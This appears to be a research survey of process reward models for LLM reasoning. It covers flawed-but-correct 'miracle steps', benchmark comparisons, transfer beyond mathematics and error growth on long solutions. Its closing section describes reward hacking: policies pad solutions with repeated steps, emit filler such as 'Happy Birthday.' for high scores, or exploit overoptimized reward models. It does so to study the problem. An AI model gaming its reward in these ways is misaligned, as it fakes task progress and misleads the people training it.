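Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a model gets from bad reasoning to a right answer. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on final answers alone and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, which four annotators with advanced mathematical training then applied and helped refine. The final list has six types:

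| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
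| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws vary a lot in seriousness. One extra line can often repair a missing check that x is not zero, but a Miracle Step leaves out the derivation itself. The count also depends on how strict the annotators are. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft let their annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so their rates are not directly comparable with these rates.

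Mang and colleagues also published human verdicts on 859 solutions with right answers, drawn from the model above and a second version trained with a reward for sound reasoning. The annotators judged 304 of the solutions (35%) unsound. The rate was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME 2024 and 45% on AMC 2023 (both American mathematics competitions), and 53% on OlympiadBench. For the model trained only on final answers, the rate across all four benchmarks was 38%.

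To check more solutions, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had found unsound, but also 93 of the 555 they had accepted. It therefore wrongly flagged about one in six sound solutions, though the paper describes such errors as very few. As a result, accuracy figures that rely on this judge probably make the reasoning look somewhat worse than it is.

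To investigate where Miracle Steps come from, the researchers made the model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw. This suggests that the model often has some access to the answer before it reasons, perhaps because it saw the problem in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. Some of these answers may just be easier to guess.

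Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. The team selected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning. Each larger model attempted every question once. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, these are not typical error rates. o4-mini also often showed so little working that the annotators struggled to judge its reasoning. All four models date from 2025.

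### How PRMs score these solutions

A PRM should be especially useful when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, because an answer key can't detect the error. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 such cases in ProcessBench. Their two released PRMs identified the error in 53.9% and 58.1% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets. The best of the other nine was one they had trained on PRM800K's human labels, at 38.2%, and the best from another team reached 27.8%.

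Those averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every case counts equally, the released PRMs identified about 56% and 66% of the errors. Skywork-PRM-7B, the PRM from another team, falls from 27.8% to about 17%, because four successes on GSM8K had greatly raised its average.

Best-of-N accuracy conceals these differences. The table compares it with ProcessBench F1 for several of the same team's reward models. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks, with the product of the step scores used to rank solutions:

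| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels (Qwen data) | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, LLM judge labels (Qwen data) | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| ORM, 72 billion parameters | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Released PRM, 7 billion parameters | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Released PRM, 72 billion parameters | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Their best-of-8 scores differ by only one point, so their order on that test is weak evidence, but a 16-point difference in finding errors almost disappears in those scores. The ORM is a clearer example because it almost matches the best PRM at picking answers but is the worst of the six at finding mistakes.

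Zhang and colleagues also found that four PRMs from other teams each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If solutions averaged seven steps and the lowest scores were spread evenly, the figure would be about 14%. The final step usually states the answer, and under the minimum or product rule the lowest score has the most influence on which solution wins. These PRMs were therefore behaving much like ORMs. Zhang and colleagues blame this on developers optimizing PRMs for best-of-N. The training labels are another plausible cause, since at least three of the four PRMs learned their step scores from final answers.

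Two ways of ranking solutions with the same PRM can give similar answer accuracy but choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) scored 32 solutions per question with the smaller released Qwen PRM and ranked them twice, once by the product of the step scores and once by their geometric mean, which removes the product's penalty for length. On 500 GSM8K questions, both rules got 447 right, but they chose different solutions to 121 of the questions. On MATH-500, they got 372 and 369 right and chose different solutions to 216. The study did not establish which of those solutions were better reasoned, and this can't be determined from the accuracy figures.

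### PRMBench

ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that labels every step and sorts the errors by type, with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The team started with fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include specified errors. Volunteers checked 10% of the results and judged over 92% of those changes correct and reasonable.

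The benchmark has nine categories in three groups. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules used in settings where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and alternative correct solutions, which a PRM should accept as correct.

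In one example, the altered solution uses a formula for the sum of two sines when the problem needs their product, but it still ends at the right value, 1/8. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored the six misguided steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, not far below the sound steps before them.

The main score, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps:

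PRMScore = ½ · F1(wrong steps) + ½ · F1(correct steps)

PRMScore doesn't fall to zero for a PRM that approves everything, unlike ProcessBench F1. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so such a PRM would get an F1 of 0 on wrong steps and about 91 on correct steps, for a PRMScore of roughly 46. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0.

The best model at publication, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.8, and the larger released Qwen PRM scored 68.2. Humans scored 83.8. That figure comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who covered 450 cases between them, so experts might score higher. Part of the gap also comes from the test counting redundant steps as errors. A redundant step can be correct, and training a PRM only on correctness doesn't teach it to mark such steps down. The Qwen PRM did worst on redundant steps, scoring 50.4 against 80.2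 for humans. On soundness, the gap was smaller, at 73.9 against 84.3.

Several PRMs were far too lenient. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of correct steps as correct but only 21.2% of wrong steps as wrong. For a PRM from the RLHFlow project, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%.

Song and colleagues then compared PRMScore with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs. The rank correlation was −0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. This means the two tests ranked 10 of the 21 pairs of PRMs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM ranked last on PRMBench but beat the smaller Qwen PRM on best-of-8, 74.3% to 73.4%. All seven scored within 2.4 points of each other on best-of-8, so small changes could reorder them, and the test is not much use for comparing PRMs.

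Scores have since risen. In November 2026, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues) reported 73.9 and 74.6 for generative PRMs with 4 and 14 billion parameters. These models read the rest of the solution before judging a step, which helps them recognise a detour that later proves useful. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a higher score of 76.5 from July 2025 for DG-PRM, a method used with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All three scores are below the human figure.

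GPRM's results call for some caution because its training data included difficult examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. The altered steps are new, but a PRM trained on the original problem and its correct solution may detect the changes more easily.

Newer general models also do well on other tests of step checking. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists results on one of them, Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 judged individual steps with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% and scored 70.6% on a separate error-identification task.

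### When picking the right answer is enough

Best-of-N accuracy measures what users need when they will use only the final answer and their problems resemble those in the test. For these users, a flawed derivation that nobody reads does no harm if the PRM picks more right answers.

But a PRM still has to beat methods that need no step labels, and many don't. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, a plain majority vote averaged 66.2%, more than any of the earlier PRMs. Their own larger PRM reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the ORM of the same size. If the only goal is to select answers, there is little reason to collect step labels.

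Good test scores don't make up for weak step checking when the steps themselves matter. A mathematical proof has no final answer to match, and a student who copies a method from a solution needs the method to be valid. Guided search has to score solutions before they reach an answer. In reinforcement learning, a high score for an unsound step makes the policy more likely to write such steps again. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft point out that keeping only solutions with right answers as training data doesn't avoid the problem, because some of those solutions have flawed steps, and the model may learn the answers without the reasoning.

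## Performance outside mathematics and on long reasoning

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics problems, and on subjects such as law and history they pick answers hardly better than a majority vote does. Training on a wider mix of subjects helps, but in a controlled comparison across 14 subjects, a PRM picked answers no better than an ORM built from the same language model. Long solutions are also a problem because each extra step gives a PRM another chance to mark a correct step as wrong.

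### What mathematics has and other subjects lack

A mathematics problem usually has one answer that a program can check, and Monte Carlo labelling requires such an answer. Solutions also divide easily into steps, often one calculation per line, and a reader can check most steps, such as 48 − 15 = 33 in the pencil problem, using only what is on the page.

Legal reasoning is harder to check this way. One exam question asks whether a court should admit a neighbor's testimony that the plaintiff "always crosses the street outside the crosswalk". A solution calls this evidence of a habit, states that courts admit such evidence, and picks the matching option. The rule it relies on is not in the question, and how regular behavior must be to count as a habit is a matter of degree. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used this solution to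 train a generative PRM. The example check, written by a language model, includes doubt about whether seeing someone do this "frequently" is enough and a note that some jurisdictions require more, but it accepts every step.

Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to get an answer key for subjects outside mathematics, but these questions work poorly with Monte Carlo labelling. If eight continuations from an incorrect step each end in a random choice among ten options, there is a 57% chance that at least one matches the key and the step is labelled correct.

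In medicine, a step can follow logically from the one before and still get a fact about a drug wrong. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable checking requires clinical evidence from outside the solution. In programming, tests can check a finished program, but usually not a half-written function or the reasoning behind it.

Agents raise a different difficulty because a step such as a search query has to be judged by its usefulness rather than its truth, and its usefulness depends on what the search returns. This loose connection between steps and success also limited TIPS on agent tasks. Monte Carlo labelling would require repeating the agent's actions many times, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

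### Mathematics PRMs on other subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 14 subjects with up to ten answer options each. They used about 150 questions per subject and generated solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 solutions, and the change in percentage points when the votes are weighted by a PRM's scores. One PRM was trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data and the other on PRM800K's human labels.

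| Subject | Majority vote | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | PRM800K PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |

The gain of 0.35 points in law is equal to about half a question, so the order of the lower rows is not meaningful. But the larger gains are all in subjects that involve calculation.

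To train a PRM for all 14 subjects, Zeng and colleagues collected 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to find the first bad step in each solution, if there was one, with a prompt that contained the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions in which it had found no bad step and 70% of those in which it had found one, and estimated that about three quarters of the dataset had correct labels.

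The judge relied heavily on the correct answer and the definitions in its prompt. When the team removed both, agreement on the solutions that had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%. The definitions also count a step as bad if it contradicts the correct answer or is hard to verify, so the labels mix the soundness of a step with its outcome and clarity.

Even with these labels, the new PRM, VersaPRM, did better than the mathematics PRMs in every subject. In law, it improved on a majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. These gains could have come just from learning the format of MMLU-Pro questions, so the researchers trained two more PRMs on equally large parts of the data, one with only mathematics questions and the other with a random mix of subjects. The PRM trained on the mix did better outside mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics too.

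The base model's general knowledge also seems to matter. A version built on a Qwen model specialized in mathematics did worse than one built on a general Llama model, and the researchers attributed this to gaps in the Qwen model's knowledge. Adding 73,829 artificial errors to the training data made no significant difference.

In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a PRM to judge whether the steps fit together instead of whether each one is factually right. They report consistent gains outside mathematics. This training method avoids the need for expert labels in every subject, but a coherent argument built on the wrong legal rule or the wrong dose could still score well.

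### Four reward models across 14 subjects

VersaPRM's results don't show whether step scores caused the gains, since an ORM trained on the same solutions might have done as well. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM. The generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution before giving a single verdict, while the generative PRM stops at the first step it labels wrong. In each comparison, all four started from the same language model.

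They first repeated the usual test in mathematics, training on PRM800K and choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the discriminative ORM also did worse than a majority vote. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. In this test the ORMs' labels came from the human step labels, and a solution counted as right only if every step was right.

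For the other subjects, the team trained the reward models on Zeng and colleagues' data and tested them on 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions. Five language models wrote the solutions. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy for reward models with 14 billion parameters:

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
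| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative ORM scored highest in every row. The discriminative PRM, which did better than the discriminative ORM in mathematics, only tied with it here. The generative PRM's average was level with those of the two discriminative models, and it scored higher than both on solutions from gemma and the larger Llama, although Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive. Its main weakness is computing time. It needs about 60 times as much per solution as the discriminative PRM to get the same result, and the generative ORM needs more than 100 times as much.

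The same reward models, without further training, also chose answers on three specialist tests. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions from SmolLM3-3B and roughly matched it on those from gemma. The team excluded the other three solution-generating models from these two exams because they did worse than random guessing.

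The choice of language models is fair, but the labels favor the ORMs. Outside mathematics, the ORMs were trained on labels from an exact answer key, while the PRMs were trained on labels from a judge that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. For solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these better labels raised the discriminative PRM's score by 1.0 point and the generative PRM's by 0.6, but both remained more than 3 points behind the generative ORM. Only labels from human experts could show how much of the gap comes from step scoring itself.

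These are also best-of-N tests, so they provide little evidence about step checking. The generative ORM does look at the steps, since it is prompted to verify the solution step by step. It differs mainly in giving one verdict after reading the whole solution. The result is evidence against scoring steps separately and combining the scores, but it doesn't show that checking the steps is useless.

### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

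To test how label errors affect PRMs, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step, then measured how well the PRMs predicted whether answers on GSM8K were correct. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the noise, and the generative PRM was less so. (In the introduction to the paper's first version, Lee and colleagues mistakenly named the discriminative ORM as the sensitive model, which they later corrected.) Random flips are only a rough stand-in for real label errors.

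If the generative PRM tolerates noise, its weaker performance outside mathematics must have another cause. Lee and colleagues blame consensus filtering. The language model QwQ-32B wrote the example checks for training, and the team kept only those that agreed with the labels. Only one verdict had to agree for the ORM, but for the PRM every verdict up to the first error had to agree, which is much less likely in a long solution. If a checker has an independent 95% chance of agreeing with each step label, it agrees with all of them in 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step ones.

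The filter kept 51% of the checks for the ORM and 28% for the PRM, but only 13.5% for the PRM in engineering. The researchers measured the effect on length with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps by which solutions would have to grow or shrink for the training set to match the test set. Filtering raised this distance from 0.2 to 0.5 for the ORM and to 3.1 for the PRM. The generative PRM gained less over a majority vote in subjects where the distance was larger (correlation −0.625).

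However, a looser filter that kept 45.5% of the checks and cut the distance to 2.0 raised best-of-16 accuracy by less than 0.6 points. It may also have let in more faulty checks, which would hide some of the benefit of longer solutions. The loss of long solutions is real, but the evidence that it caused the poor results is mostly a correlation across 14 subjects.

### How errors add up with length

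Even a PRM with perfect training data would make some mistakes, and a long solution gives it more chances to make them. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and one flag is enough to reject a solution. If the mistakes are independent, it rejects a correct 10-step solution with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, and a correct 50-step solution with probability 64%. To reject only 18% of correct 50-step solutions, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.4% of correct steps.

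Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a PRM estimates the probability that a solution is right by multiplying its step scores. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum, so the error in the estimate, Δ, is the sum of the errors at the T steps. Each of these has a systematic part, such as a tendency to score a certain kind of step too high, and a random part. Let σ² be the least variance the random part can have at any step. The variance of the sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of steps. A negative covariance means that two errors tend to cancel. If the covariances add up to no less than −γT, the average squared error satisfies

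E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2γ) T

For example, if σ² is 0.04 and γ is 0.005, the average squared error is at least 0.3 at 10 steps and 1.5 at 50. The estimated probability is then typically off by a factor of about 1.7 at 10 steps and 3.4 at 50. The lower bound is higher for a generative PRM that samples one written check, because sampling adds variance at every step. For ORMs, the paper gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on T.

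These results rest on strong assumptions. If γ is at least σ²/2, the right side is zero or negative, and the bound is trivial because a squared error can't be negative. The theorem assumes that γ is smaller. Errors could cancel more than this assumption allows if, for instance, a PRM often registers a mistake one step late, scoring the step that contains it too high and the next too low. The later version of the paper assumes instead that errors are correlated only within a window of k steps, with each covariance at least −ρ. The bound becomes (σ² − 2kρ)T, so with a window of five steps, it is positive only if ρ is less than a tenth of σ².

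The ORM result rests on an even stronger assumption. Its bound is constant because the theorem assumes that the variance of the ORM's error doesn't grow with length. But an ORM has to process the same 50 steps, and the proof doesn't rule out that it also becomes less reliable. The theory also multiplies step scores, while the experiments used the minimum, and it assumes that a right answer means every step was right. In best-of-N, a larger error does harm only if it changes which solution ranks first.

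The experiments support part of the argument. On MMLU-Pro, both PRMs got considerably worse than the ORMs at predicting right answers as solutions grew from one or two steps to 14 or more. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over a majority vote was statistically significant only for the generative PRM, at −0.608. It was −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53 to be significant at the usual level.

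### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Longer solutions also contain more corrections. In the pencil problem, a solution might contain 48 − 15 = 36, then "wait, that should be 33", and still reach the right answer, 11. A PRM that has learned the first-error rule gives the subtraction a low score and treats everything after it as wrong. Even if a PRM scores the correction highly, the minimum rule gives the whole solution the subtraction's low score, so it ranks below a solution with no mistakes or one whose mistake the PRM missed.

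The training data can make this worse. Zeng and colleagues tell the judge that a good step can correct an earlier mistake. But they remove every step after the first bad one from their dataset, so it gives the PRM no examples of corrections labeled as good.

Lee and colleagues tested the problem on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the total. The PRMs were particularly poor at recognizing that these answers were right. With larger language models, the ORMs got better at this and the PRMs got worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the first-error rule more thoroughly. To check that the ORMs weren't just recognizing memorized answers, the researchers replaced the steps before the final answer with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so they were using the steps.

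However, only some of the 521 solutions in this test set correct a mistake. Others make an unjustified assumption or two errors that cancel. The Qwen team used the same solutions to test whether PRMs notice bad reasoning behind a right answer, so it counts rejecting one of them as correct, while Lee and colleagues count it as an error. The 15.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often these solutions recover, and a good step checker would, by design, do badly on part of the test. To separate the recoveries from the rest, researchers would need labels that show whether a later step repairs the mistake.

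### Guiding reasoning models

Self-correction is most common in reasoning models, which write long working with checks and false starts before they answer. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested whether a PRM could guide them. They used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM with three reasoning models and four standard mathematics models. At each step, the model wrote five candidates, the PRM scored them, and the search kept the best one. A step ended at a blank line, which may cut a reasoning model's working into fragments such as a single remark or doubt. (DeepSeek's developers also named the difficulty of defining a step as a drawback of PRMs.)

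The table shows accuracy for a single unguided attempt and for guided search, in percent:

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| **Standard models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
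| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

All 12 results for the standard models improved, while eight of the nine for the reasoning models got worse. The exception was the DeepSeek model's score on OlympiadBench, which rose from 24% to 41.5%, even though the model solved only 32% of the problems when given four unguided attempts at each. The paper's discussion doesn't mention this result and states that guidance consistently failed to help reasoning models. The same model's unguided score on MATH-500 is also surprisingly low, well below that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the setup may have cut its reasoning short.

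Dontsov and colleagues then examined the PRM's 28 layers, each of which turns the text into a set of numbers called activations. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting the PRM's final score from the activations. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For standard models' steps, R² started near zero and rose mainly in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' steps, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers usually capture simple properties of a text, so the researchers took this as a sign that the PRM was scoring these steps by their appearance.

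They also trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on only some of the text. In the middle of the network, 50 features were reliably more active on reasoning models' output. Forty of them responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and the other ten responded to mathematical content.

That doesn't prove that formatting determined the scores. The researchers selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and since both kinds solve the same sort of problem, most of the differences would naturally be in style. A stronger test would be to switch these features off and check whether the scores changed or guidance improved. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one PRM and three reasoning models, and that they didn't explore retraining the PRM on reasoning models' output. In their experiments,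 the PRM helped DeepSeekMath on all three tests, which is a useful clue about the cause because that model had also gone through reinforcement learning but hadn't learned to write long reasoning.

A PRM may still help a reasoning model if it ranks finished solutions instead of choosing each step. Zeng and colleagues used VersaPRM to weight the votes of 16 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to law questions, and this did slightly better than a plain majority vote. They tested only law because of the cost.

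### From mathematics to code

PRMs trained on mathematics transfer better to programming than to law or history. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each PRM chose among several solutions to programming problems. These are the averages over four coding benchmarks:

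| Solutions written by | Single attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM won 8 of the 12 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 2. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that PRMs generalize across domains. Programming does resemble mathematics in that a reader can often check the logic without outside facts. But the code PRM is a weak baseline because a language model labelled its training steps, while part of the mathematics data came from PRM800K's human annotators. Noisy labels could have cancelled out the advantage of training on code.

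The mathematics PRM's lead over a majority vote also shrank, from 4.7 points for the smallest model to 2.4 for the larger coding model and 1.1 for QwQ, the only reasoning model of the three. On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, both PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote of QwQ's solutions. These results fit Dontsov and colleagues' finding, although a PRM may simply have less to add when the model is stronger.

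### Medicine and agents

Exam questions in law and medicine have answer keys, but much professional work has none. Lee and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that their results might not carry over to open-ended tasks. A legal memo can't be checked against a multiple-choice answer from A to J, so answer-based ORMs and Monte Carlo labelling have no correct answer to use. Some recent work therefore changes what counts as a good step.

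*FaithMed* (2026) scores a medical model's steps against the stages of evidence-based medicine. The model should first ask a suitable question, then search for and find useful evidence, appraise it, apply it to the case, and include an assessment in its answer. A step's reward depends on how it compares with other steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence. This method can reward careful work even when nobody knows the right answer, but following the procedure doesn't guarantee that the medical conclusion is right.

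*MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for PRMs on clinical reasoning, includes safety-level annotations, but its main results use a prompt that covers only whether each step is correct. Those results count harmless and dangerous errors equally, so a PRM could score well while missing the errors most likely to hurt a patient.

For agents, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has human labels for how effective each step is, which suits actions that are neither true nor false. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) evaluates single decisions by agents that use tools. It found that larger and more capable models make better PRMs, and that reinforcement learning showed promise for transfer to new situations. Judging a decision requires some knowledge of what the tool will do, which the text of the step may not contain.

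## How models learn to game step scores

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's reward goes up but its work doesn't improve. Suppose a PRM gives the false step 48 − 15 = 36 a score of 0.9. If the PRM only ranks a few finished solutions, this scoring error matters when one of them contains that step. In training, the policy writes thousands of solutions and learns to make the arithmetic mistake more often because the PRM rewards it.

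### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models that score whole responses. Because human judgments cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then optimized a policy against each smaller model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

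They described the gold reward R with two formulas. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the damage that follows. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, best-of-N does best at a distance of 5 and has lost the whole gain at 10. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold rewards. Penalizing the distance had about the same effect as stopping training early.

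Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of score still brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gain is smaller than the rise in score, but it never becomes a loss. A loss requires other errors, such as high scores for unusual text that the reward model never saw in training. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

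*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives a recent example. Its reward model gave each solution a single score and scored short ones slightly higher. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 training steps, and its validation score fell by 17 points. The paper calls such a bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". DeepSeek's developers avoided learned rewards for reasoning partly because of this risk.

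### Why a reward at every step adds ways to cheat

A policy that receives a single score per solution can only learn to raise that score, but one that receives a score for each step also controls how many scores there are and where each step begins and ends.

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can raise it by adding steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that a PRM can lead a policy to repeat unnecessary steps for a higher total. In the pencil problem, restating that there are 48 pencils could earn another 0.95 each time.

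*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts such bonuses with potential-based shaping, in which each step earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a rating of how promising a position is, s and s′ are the positions before and after the step, and γ discounts later rewards. When γ is 1, the bonuses add up to the last rating minus the first, however many steps lie between, so a model gains nothing by repeating steps. This isn't true of a plain sum of PRM scores, which repetition can increase.

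Averaging the scores doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out the effect of adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution that has k steps with an average score of r:

change in average = m / (k + m) · (u − r)

The wrong solution to the pencil problem has four steps that average 0.59. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.77, and adding 26 raises it above the correct solution's 0.90. The minimum step score stays at 0.10 no matter how many of these restatements the policy adds. But scoring by the minimum rewards a policy for writing fewer steps, because any new step could become the lowest-scoring one.

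*Stop Summation* (2025) describes three failures during training. One policy wrote out its thinking but never solved the problem. Another put its whole solution into one very long step, because the baseline subtracted from the rewards penalized solutions with more steps. A third wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and got high scores. The PRM scored each step using only the text up to that step, so it could not detect that no solution would follow.

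Repetition is a common sign of reward hacking. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from an ordinary PRM climbed quickly while the policy's output became repetitive and its accuracy fell. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports something similar in a model that writes critiques. After long training on a reward for matching human critiques, the model repeated identical points, which raised this reward while the reward for its final judgments fell.

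### Reward Under Attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork and Qwen PRMs, first on edited solutions and then as the only reward in training. They used the last step's score for the Skywork PRMs and the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM, to match what each had learned to predict.

For the first test, GPT-4o edited ProcessBench cases in eight ways. Four of the edits kept the meaning: rephrasing, adding words, removing words, and reordering the text within a step. These lowered the average score by 0.04 at most. The other four should have lowered it a lot. The table gives the average change for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs:

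| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
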